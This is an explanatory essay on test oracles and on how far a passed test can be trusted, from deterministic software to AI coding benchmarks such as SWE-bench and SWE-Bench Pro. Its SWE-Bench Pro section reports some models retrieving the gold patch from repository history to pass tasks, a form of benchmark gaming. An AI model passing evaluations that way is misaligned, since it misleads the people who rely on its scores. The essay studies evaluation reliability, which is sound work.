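# What a passed evaluation means for AI systems: the test oracle in deterministic software and in AI evaluation

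## What a test oracle is and what a pass means for deterministic software

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. It can be an expected value in the test, a specification, a second program or a person. Most programmers hardly notice their oracles, because comparing one number with another takes little thought.

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems also need an oracle. They run the system on a suite, which is a set of test cases run together, and count how many outputs pass. But many tasks, such as summarising a document or answering a patient's question, have no single correct output, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge the answer. The system under test may also answer differently each time. A pass may therefore mean less than it does for ordinary software. How much less depends on what a pass means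 for ordinary software, which a very small program can show.

### The four parts of a test

A test consists of an input, the system under test, the output and the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the four parts with a function called isLeapYear, which should return true for leap years and false for all other years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years, but 1900 is not.

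A programmer might test isLeapYear by running it on 1900. The function is the system under test, 1900 is the input, and whatever the function returns is the output. The oracle compares that output with the expected answer, false. If the two match, the test passes.

Comparing an output with the expected answer is easy, but the tester first has to know the expected answer. For leap years, anyone can look up the rule. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of finding a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct.

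### What a pass rests on

Suppose a test checks that isLeapYear returns false for 1900, and it passes. The result shows only that the output matched the expected value once. Programmers also believe that the function will return false the next time it runs on 1900, that 1900 was in fact not a leap year, and that the function probably handles 2100 correctly too. Each of these beliefs needs separate justification.

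The belief about tomorrow depends on the code giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. Programmers call such code deterministic. isLeapYear is deterministic because it does arithmetic on one number and uses no clock, network or random numbers. A single run (one execution of the system on one test case) therefore shows what every later run of the same code on 1900 will produce.

The belief about 1900 is justified only if the expected value is right, and the test cannot check that. A tester who remembers only "every fourth year" will write down true, and the correct function will then fail while a faulty one passes. A tester who copies the answer from another program will also copy any mistake in it. Microsoft Excel treats 29 February 1900 as a real date, an error its makers kept for compatibility with the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, so a tester who relied on Excel would also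 write down true.

The belief about 2100 rests on the structure of the code. The pass on 1900 alone gives little reason for it, because a function that returns false for every year would also pass. So would one that omits the 400-year exception, and a tester would only discover that fault by trying a year like 2000. If a programmer reads the code and sees that the answer depends only on whether the year is divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400, then only four combinations are possible, and tests on 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 cover every year. For someone who hasn't read the code, the same four passes would rule out very little, since the function might contain a special case for 1987.

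The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs of factors, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to take its structure into account.

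### From Howden to the survey of 2015

The term "test oracle" first appeared in a paper by the computer scientist William Howden. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (Howden, 1978) described two ways of studying testing. One was to identify when tests can formally prove a program correct, and the other was to count how often different testing strategies reveal errors in a collection of programs. By 1981 Howden had defined an oracle generally as an external mechanism for checking output for correctness, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements.

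Michael Bolton quotes that definition on his testing blog, DevelopSense, but thinks it puts too much weight on correctness. He argues that an output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that the oracle may contain bugs or be out of date. A calculator that displays the right answer in white on a white background passes the check but is useless. Bolton prefers to call an oracle a means of recognising a problem. By his definition, a tester can have an oracle without knowing the right answer. For example, a tester can tell that a program is wrong if it gives 4.2 for the cosine of 72, because no cosine exceeds 1.

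Elaine Weyuker had already emphasized this in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Her subject was programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. She and a colleague, Davis, had proposed testing such programs with a pseudo-oracle, a second version that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language. When the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams can make the same mistake, such as forgetting the 400-year exception.

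Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, does not need the second program. It relies on metamorphic relations, which must hold between the outputs of several runs if the program is correct. For a program that computes sines, one such relation is sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who has no independent value for sin(1.234) to a hundred digits can still run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The program may still have a fault if they agree, since one that returned 0.5 for every input would also satisfy the relation. The relations need not involve numbers. A hotel search with a price filter should return a subset of what the same search returns without it, and a tester can check this without knowing what the full list should contain.

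*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, such as a precise statement of the calendar rule for isLeapYear. A derived oracle draws on other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle or a metamorphic relation. An implicit oracle checks only for things that are almost always wrong, such as a crash, so it requires no knowledge of the program's purpose. When none of these is available, a person has to inspect the output, and the survey treats the effort this takes as a research problem in its own right.

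The survey also defines terms that apply to AI evaluation with little change. An oracle D is a function that returns true or false for a given behaviour of the system, and it need not cover every behaviour. The survey compares D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a). An oracle that checks only for crashes is far from sound, since it will accept "true" for 1900. One that accepts only the exact text "false", and so rejects "False", is sound but not complete.

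Barr and colleagues then relax the definition. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain verdict, which suits cases where certainty is too hard to get or some imprecision is tolerable. Such an oracle must be right appreciably more than half the time, and repetition can then make up for its unreliability. If each verdict is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a majority of 101 verdicts is right about 98 percent of the time. The independence matters a great deal, because if an oracle tends to be wrong about a particular output, collecting more verdicts on that output makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This definition was fairly specialised in 2015, but is much less so now that a language model can act as the oracle.

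### The objection that AI is not special

A software engineer could fairly say that nothing described so far is unique to AI, and that a pass in ordinary software has never been as reliable as the leap-year example suggests.

Passing tests has never proved a program correct. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He also calculated that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, that probability is about 37 percent.

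Most programs also lacked a good oracle. According to Barr and colleagues, testers in industry mostly work without formal specifications or automated oracles and check behaviour by hand. People are sometimes poor oracles. The survey cites an experiment with Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and proposes rules the program seems to obey. Users asked to separate the correct rules from the incorrect ones misclassified half of the incorrect ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay for instructors, treats all oracles as heuristics, useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

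Some tests are flaky, meaning that they both pass and fail on unchanged code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5 percent of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16 percent of its tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84 percent of the cases where a passing test began to fail. A later post on Google's testing blog put the share of flaky tests at only 1.65 percent overall, but above 25 percent for tests that used the Android emulator. The two overall shares probably don't measure the same thing, because a test observed for longer has more chances to give a flaky result. For example, a test that fails once in a thousand runs will usually pass every time if it is run only a dozen times. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), researchers ran the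 tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases and found 62 flaky tests among 27,026.

Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) starts from the position that every real test is flaky to some extent, so that the useful question is how flaky. The model behind it gives each test two numbers. One, p_b, is the probability that the code or its surroundings are in a bad state, in which case the test fails however often it runs. The other, p_f, is the probability that the test fails although everything is in order. If engineers retry a failed test once, there are three possible outcomes:

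- pass at the first attempt: (1 − p_b)(1 − p_f)
- fail, then pass: (1 − p_b) p_f (1 − p_f)
- fail twice: p_b + (1 − p_b) p_f²

A test can fail even when the code works, with probability p_f. Facebook found that p_f could not fall below about 10 percent in some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole product at once. For unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code, the floor was well under 1 percent. If p_f is 10 percent and the probability that the code is broken, p_b, is 2 percent, a test run twice fails both times in about 3 percent of cases. About a third of those double failures occur when the code works.

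Facebook's engineers also noticed that developers trust a pass but take a failure as a hint to run the test again. The post offers no theoretical justification for this habit. Retrying makes a reported failure more believable but a reported pass less so. At Google, a test marked "flaky" reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Suppose the program has a real bug that shows up in one run out of five. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the test will almost always report a pass despite the bug.

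Google (2016) said in reply to a reader's comment that it kept no accurate count of flaky tests that masked real bugs. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) provide a partial count in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*. They classified 559 reports of flakiness that developers of the database SAP HANA had fixed. In 36 of them, about 6 percent, the cause was a defect in the application being tested. The figure is approximate because language models assigned most of the labels, and their agreement with human annotators was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

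### What the objection leaves standing

The engineer is right on every count. Software tests can be uncertain too, so it is a mistake to treat only AI tests that way. But these weaknesses undermine different reasons for trusting a pass, and engineers working on ordinary software can usually rely on the reasons that remain.

Dijkstra's remark concerns the step from tested inputs to untested ones. It does not cast doubt on repeatability or the expected value. A sound multiplier that returned the right product for one pair of factors will return it again. To justify the step to untested inputs, Dijkstra proposed studying the structure. Tests can show the absence of bugs in some cases, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out in a commentary on his remark. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, trying them all proves it correct, provided that the tester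 has the right answer for each.

Weyuker's non-testable programs have no expected value to check their output against. Many still give the same output for the same input, and their developers can read the code, test the parts whose answers they know, and look for metamorphic relations. A pass is then partial evidence about a program that is fixed and can be inspected.

Flaky tests reduce repeatability, but their expected values are usually still valid. Berndt and colleagues classified 57 of their 559 reports, about 10 percent, as "oracle brittleness", where the test demanded too much. In one example, the test expected results in a certain order even though the database did not guarantee any order. Engineers can also still use the structure of the code to find the cause of the flakiness. The largest group of reports, 23 percent, came from concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same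 time and interfere with each other. Only four reports attributed the flakiness to random numbers. In SAP HANA, then, variation between runs is mostly an accident that a developer can find and remove.

An AI evaluation can lose all three supports at once. The model's output varies by design, so there is no bug to remove. A judge's opinion may replace the expected value. A programmer can read the one line of isLeapYear, but nobody can yet tell from a language model's billions of numerical weights whether it will treat 2100 as it treats 1900. Some evaluations keep a firm expected value and lose only the other two supports, and the objection is strongest for those.

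### Sampling, temperature, pass rates and confidence intervals

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

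A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose someone asks a model whether 1900 was a leap year, and only two tokens are in contention, "No" with a score of 2 and "Yes" with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the model answers "No" with probability 88 percent. At 0.5 this rises to 98 percent, and at 2 it falls to 73. As the temperature approaches 0 the top-scoring token wins every time, and at a setting of exactly 0 the software simply picks it.

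Setting the temperature to 0 restores repeatability in principle and comes close in practice. Berndt and colleagues labelled their SAP HANA reports with three language models at temperature 0, and gave each report to each model five times. Each model gave the same label in at least four of the five attempts for more than 88 percent of the reports, whereas a deterministic function would give the same label every time for all of them. One known cause of the variation is rounding. The order in which a server adds up numbers can vary with its load, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Repeatability is also only one of the things a meaningful pass depends on, because a model at temperature 0 can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

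When outputs vary, the result is a pass rate, the share of outputs that the oracle accepts, rather than a single pass or fail. If the model above answers the 1900 question 100 times at temperature 1 and the oracle accepts 88 answers, the pass rate is 88 percent. The pass rate can differ from the true accuracy, which is the share of outputs that are correct by the standard the evaluation is meant to apply. They are equal here only because the oracle's expected answer is "No".

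Another 100 runs might well give 84 or 91. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, built so that a stated share of such ranges, commonly 95 percent, contains the true value. For a pass rate p from n independent runs, a standard approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the range runs from about 82 to 94 percent. With 10,000 runs, it narrows to less than one percentage point on either side. The approximation doesn't work when every run passes, because it gives a range of zero width. An exact calculation shows that 100 passes out of 100 are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a system that fails about 3 percent of the time. A sampled system needs hundreds of runs on a single question, compared with one for isLeapYear, before anyone can say that it rarely fails on that question.

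The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but test results are often correlated. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) grouped 810 flaky tests by whether they failed together. They found that 75 percent belonged to a cluster, and that the average cluster had 13.5 tests. Thirteen failures with one cause provide little more information than one failure, so an interval calculated by counting them separately will be too narrow.

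Even a correctly computed interval accounts only for random variation in the sampled outputs, not for a mistake in the oracle. If the tester in the leap-year example had written down "Yes" as the expected answer, the oracle would have accepted 12 of the 100 outputs. The interval would have run from about 6 to 18 percent, exactly as narrow as before but centered on the wrong number.

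## Fixed tests applied to AI-written code: the SWE-bench benchmarks

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, measures how well AI systems fix problems in real software. Its oracle is an ordinary suite of software tests with fixed expected values, and no language model judges the results. The main difference from the leap-year example is that an AI system writes the code. Human developers originally wrote the tests to check a human colleague's work.

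*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies quote SWE-bench scores when they launch a model, and how other companies use them to decide which coding tools to buy.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task is based on an issue (a reported problem) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer fixed the issue with a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that usually includes new tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch (a set of edits). It does not see the tests or the developer's solution, known as the gold patch.

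Two groups of tests then grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, and they check that nothing else has broken. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

Suppose a user files an issue because isLeapYear returns true for 1900. The fail-to-pass test checks 1900, and the pass-to-pass tests check 2023 and 2024. A patch that implements the full calendar rule will pass, but so will one that adds a special case for 1900 and still gets 2100 wrong. Now suppose the original developer put the century rule in a separate function, isCommonCentury, and wrote a test that calls it directly. A correct patch without a function of that name will fail. In the terms of the survey by Barr and colleagues, an oracle that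 accepts the special case is not sound, and one that rejects the correct patch is not complete. Both problems are common in the real benchmarks.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI had already noticed in 2024 that SWE-bench's tests often rejected correct patches. In one example, the issue was that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored an argument called "copy". To pass, a patch had to produce a deprecation warning with exactly the same wording as the gold patch. The developers had settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, and nobody could have worked it out from the issue.

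OpenAI therefore worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. They flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions. In all, 68.3 percent failed the screening. OpenAI made 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified.

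By early 2026 progress on the new set had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. The company audited 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The model's inconsistent results on the same problem are a separate source of uncertainty. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

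They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82. A problem counted as flawed if its tests or its description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The flaws divide as follows:

- Narrow tests, which insist on details of one implementation: 35.5 percent, about 49 problems.
- Wide tests, which check for features the description never mentioned: 18.8 percent, about 26 problems.
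- Other flaws: 5.1 percent, about 7 problems.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the gold patch introduced and the issue does not mention. A patch that solves the problem without defining a function by that name fails with an import error before the tests start. OpenAI's example of a wide test is a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, where one pull request had fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

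The post's summary describes all 59.4 percent as having tests that reject correct solutions. According to the post's breakdown, this is certain only for the problems with narrow or wide tests, which make up a slightly smaller share of 54.3 percent, or about 75 problems.

The 82 problems that the audit found flawed make up 16 percent of the full set of 500. This is a lower bound, because the audit did not cover the other 362. It would be wrong to apply the 59.4 percent to all 500, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures. The unaudited problems probably have fewer of these tests, but they may well have more that are too lenient, since a lenient test makes a problem easier to pass and so less likely to be audited. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, now labeled "Flawed", includes the research group's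 earlier estimate of a 5 to 10 percent error rate.

The 82 problems, about 16 percent of the benchmark, may also explain why scores stopped rising. If all of them were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time.

A model can get past such a limit if it has seen the answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not explicitly ask for. While working on it, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details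 of the description for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. The experiment doesn't measure how much of any score came from memory. Contamination weakens the inference from the tested problems to new ones. This differs from a faulty oracle, because a remembered patch may be correct.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its two audits

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its designers had tried to prevent contamination and unfair tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Human experts added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names the tests rely on. People also checked the tests for relevance and flakiness.

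The top pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent.

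OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements the tests enforced, tests that covered too little of the requested feature, and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test expected two. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that covered too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 percent.

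OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. It did not name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't say which tasks were broken when it published its findings, so others can't exclude those tasks and recompute the scores.

A model can pass some tasks that are counted as broken. A model with a pass rate of 80.3 percent passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but not all. The agents put about 30 tasks in that category and the engineers about 69, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with some other flaw by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.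 The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, remembered them from training, or looked them up.

Models could look up the answers because the software environment for each task included the project's full history, which contained the gold patch. The startup Datacurve discovered this in an audit it released in May 2026 along with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 retrieved the answer in more than 12 percent of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. Retrieval accounted for about 18 percent of Opus 4.7's passes and 25 percent of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. A copy of the gold patch is correct code, so it was correct for the tests to pass it, but the pass did not show whether the model could have written the code itself. The Decoder reports that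 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June for this reason.

Datacurve mainly wanted to find out how often the tests gave the wrong verdict. It drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for a total of about 900 runs. It then used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve reports 8 percent false positives (wrong patches that passed) and 25 percent false negatives (correct patches that failed). VentureBeat gives 8.5 and 24 percent, and says that the tests were wrong in about a third of the runs. The two rates add up to a third only if both are shares of all runs. If 8.5 percent were the share of wrong patches that passed and 24 percent the share of correct patches that failed, the overall error rate would lie between those two figures. Correcting a pass rate for the oracle's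 errors requires knowing which was meant, because the correction uses sensitivity and specificity, which are shares of the correct and of the incorrect outputs respectively.

Unlike OpenAI, Datacurve chose its tasks at random, so its rates could in principle apply to the whole benchmark. But 30 tasks is a small sample, and 30 runs on a task with one bad test aren't independent evidence. The language model that checked the verdicts also makes mistakes. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome too, since the same audit found error rates of only 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. VentureBeat points out that somebody independent would need to reproduce the results. OpenAI's later audit does support the general finding that many of Pro's tests are unreliable.

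According to the *SWE-Bench Pro* code page, Scale AI removed some outdated tests in February 2026, before either audit. Some of these required the year to be 2025, so they would have rejected every patch from January 1, 2026. In October 2026, the company's main page for the benchmark mentioned neither audit.

### Wrong patches that pass

In its audits, OpenAI mostly found tests that were too strict, while researchers who started from patches that had passed found many that were too lenient.

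*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. An issue asked developers to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The only password in the original test was already text, so 25 AI-written patches without the conversion passed. They would fail for a user whose password was stored as a number.

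To find more such cases, the researchers first had a language model write tests for lines of code that the gold patch affected but the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top system fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and dropped to fifth place.

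Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. The language model had the gold patch when it wrote the new tests, so it could easily have written tests that only the gold patch satisfies. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a model to find and loosen such tests, and by checking that patches equivalent to the gold patch still passed. But they also relied on language models to decide which patches were equivalent.

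Studies in which people inspected the patches found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found that 12.75 percent of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 system were wrong but had passed. Another found that 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Averaging these figures with the 19.78 percent makes little sense because the studies covered different systems and judged errors differently. A person reading a patch can also miss a fault that a new test would reveal. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task about how a function called escape formats text. A patch could pass every test by changing only that function, even though code elsewhere that processes web addresses relied on the old format and needed a matching change.

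### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch into the code, and they consider whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions as well as whether it fixes the issue. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the benchmark's results. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

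Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the real projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided every merge rate by 0.68. For example, a merge rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. After this correction, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

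The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the 68 percent figure is based on only 47 gold patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent, and by a rough calculation, that alone would put the corrected gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. The correction also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written patch as a good human one.

METR does not take the result as evidence that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. However, METR asked the maintainers not to object when a patch came without its own tests, which favoured the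 AI systems.

Not all the rejected patches were wrong. Some failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for their style or quality. If the evaluation is meant to measure how often the model fixes the reported problem, the pass rate therefore overstates accuracy by less than 24 points. The full 24 points applies only if a patch must also meet maintainers' standards for style and quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adopts this stricter standard. Open-source maintainers write the grading criteria for each task, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on the benchmark in October 2026.

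METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests. That rate is well below the share of problems that OpenAI found to be flawed, which was at least 16 percent. But one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent, and METR did not pick the 27 issues at random.

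### Why tests for one patch judge other patches badly

These tests were reasonable for the setting they were written in, where a developer normally writes a test alongside the patch and a reviewer reads both. The developer can safely import get_annotation because the function is there. A test with a single text password is enough if the reviewer can see the line that converts other passwords to text. Reading the code gives the reviewer the kind of assurance that Dijkstra thought testing alone could never give, but a benchmark runs the tests without that review.

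SWE-bench's selection process guarantees only that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch. It does not show whether the tests would give the right result for the many other patches an AI system may submit. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it does what the software is supposed to do. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developer's version, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. A test that depends on the details of the developer's version can easily reject such a patch.

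Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much these details matter on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded tasks, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description did not give and nobody could reasonably infer. The parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Because the affected parts might simply have been harder, Ding also withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, which was known to be correct. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

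Removing the affected tests changed the systems' scores but hardly changed their ranking. A flawed oracle can thus still rank two systems correctly even when both scores are wrong. It won't always do so, as the reshuffled ranking of Yu and colleagues shows.

These problems can arise without randomness or a judge. A patch that fails because get_annotation is missing will fail the same way every time. A software engineer who objects that AI is not special is right in this case, because the same problem occurs without AI. Wu and colleagues describe repair programs from before language models whose patches passed the tests while breaking other functions. In one setup for repairing PHP, the patched interpreter helped run the tests used to evaluate it. Novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they were given but failed others.

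Better tests are possible, but people have to write them. Ding found hidden names in a third or more of the tasks on benchmarks that used release notes or AI-written summaries as descriptions, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match the tests. DeepSWE takes the second approach. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote every task from scratch, with a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, regardless of how the code is organised. This takes a lot of work, and DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, compared with 731 in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. For a system that passes 70 percent of tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 percentage points either way with 113 tasks and about 3 with 731.

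## Repeating and rewording the same test: 60,000 runs of coding agents

SWE-bench's tests normally give the same result for the same patch. But an AI system may write a different patch each time it attempts a task, and most papers and leaderboards report a score from only one attempt per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such a score depends on luck by repeatedly running the same coding agents on the same tasks, with the same tests.

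### Ten runs on every task

An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

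The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, for instance, scored 31.6 percent in its worst run and 37.0 percent in its best, with no change to the configuration. These gaps are between the extremes of ten runs, so they are larger than the typical error. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same configuration would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A developer who runs an agent once before a change and once after it can easily see a two-point improvement that the change didn't cause.

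Some differences are much too large to be luck. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent with nano-agent and 34.9 percent with R2E-Gym.

Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory make every run identical, but it did not reduce the variation in any of the configurations. These are the results with R2E-Gym, as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs:

| Model | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
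|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The slightly larger deviations at temperature 0 may be due to chance, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the drop in DeepSWE-preview's score is real. Anyone who tested this model at temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have measured a much weaker system than the one its developers recommend, and the results would still have varied between runs.

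### Why the same input gives different results

At temperature 0, runs differ partly because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Computers round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

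An agent writes thousands of tokens, so there are many points where two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, so once two runs differ by one token, they no longer have the same input. They may soon issue different commands, get different results and read different files.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. Both are very early in runs that last for thousands of tokens.

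In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed the right file and searched only there, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

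Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet most tasks come out the same way each time, so an early difference does not usually change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because small differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing tasks of different lengths.

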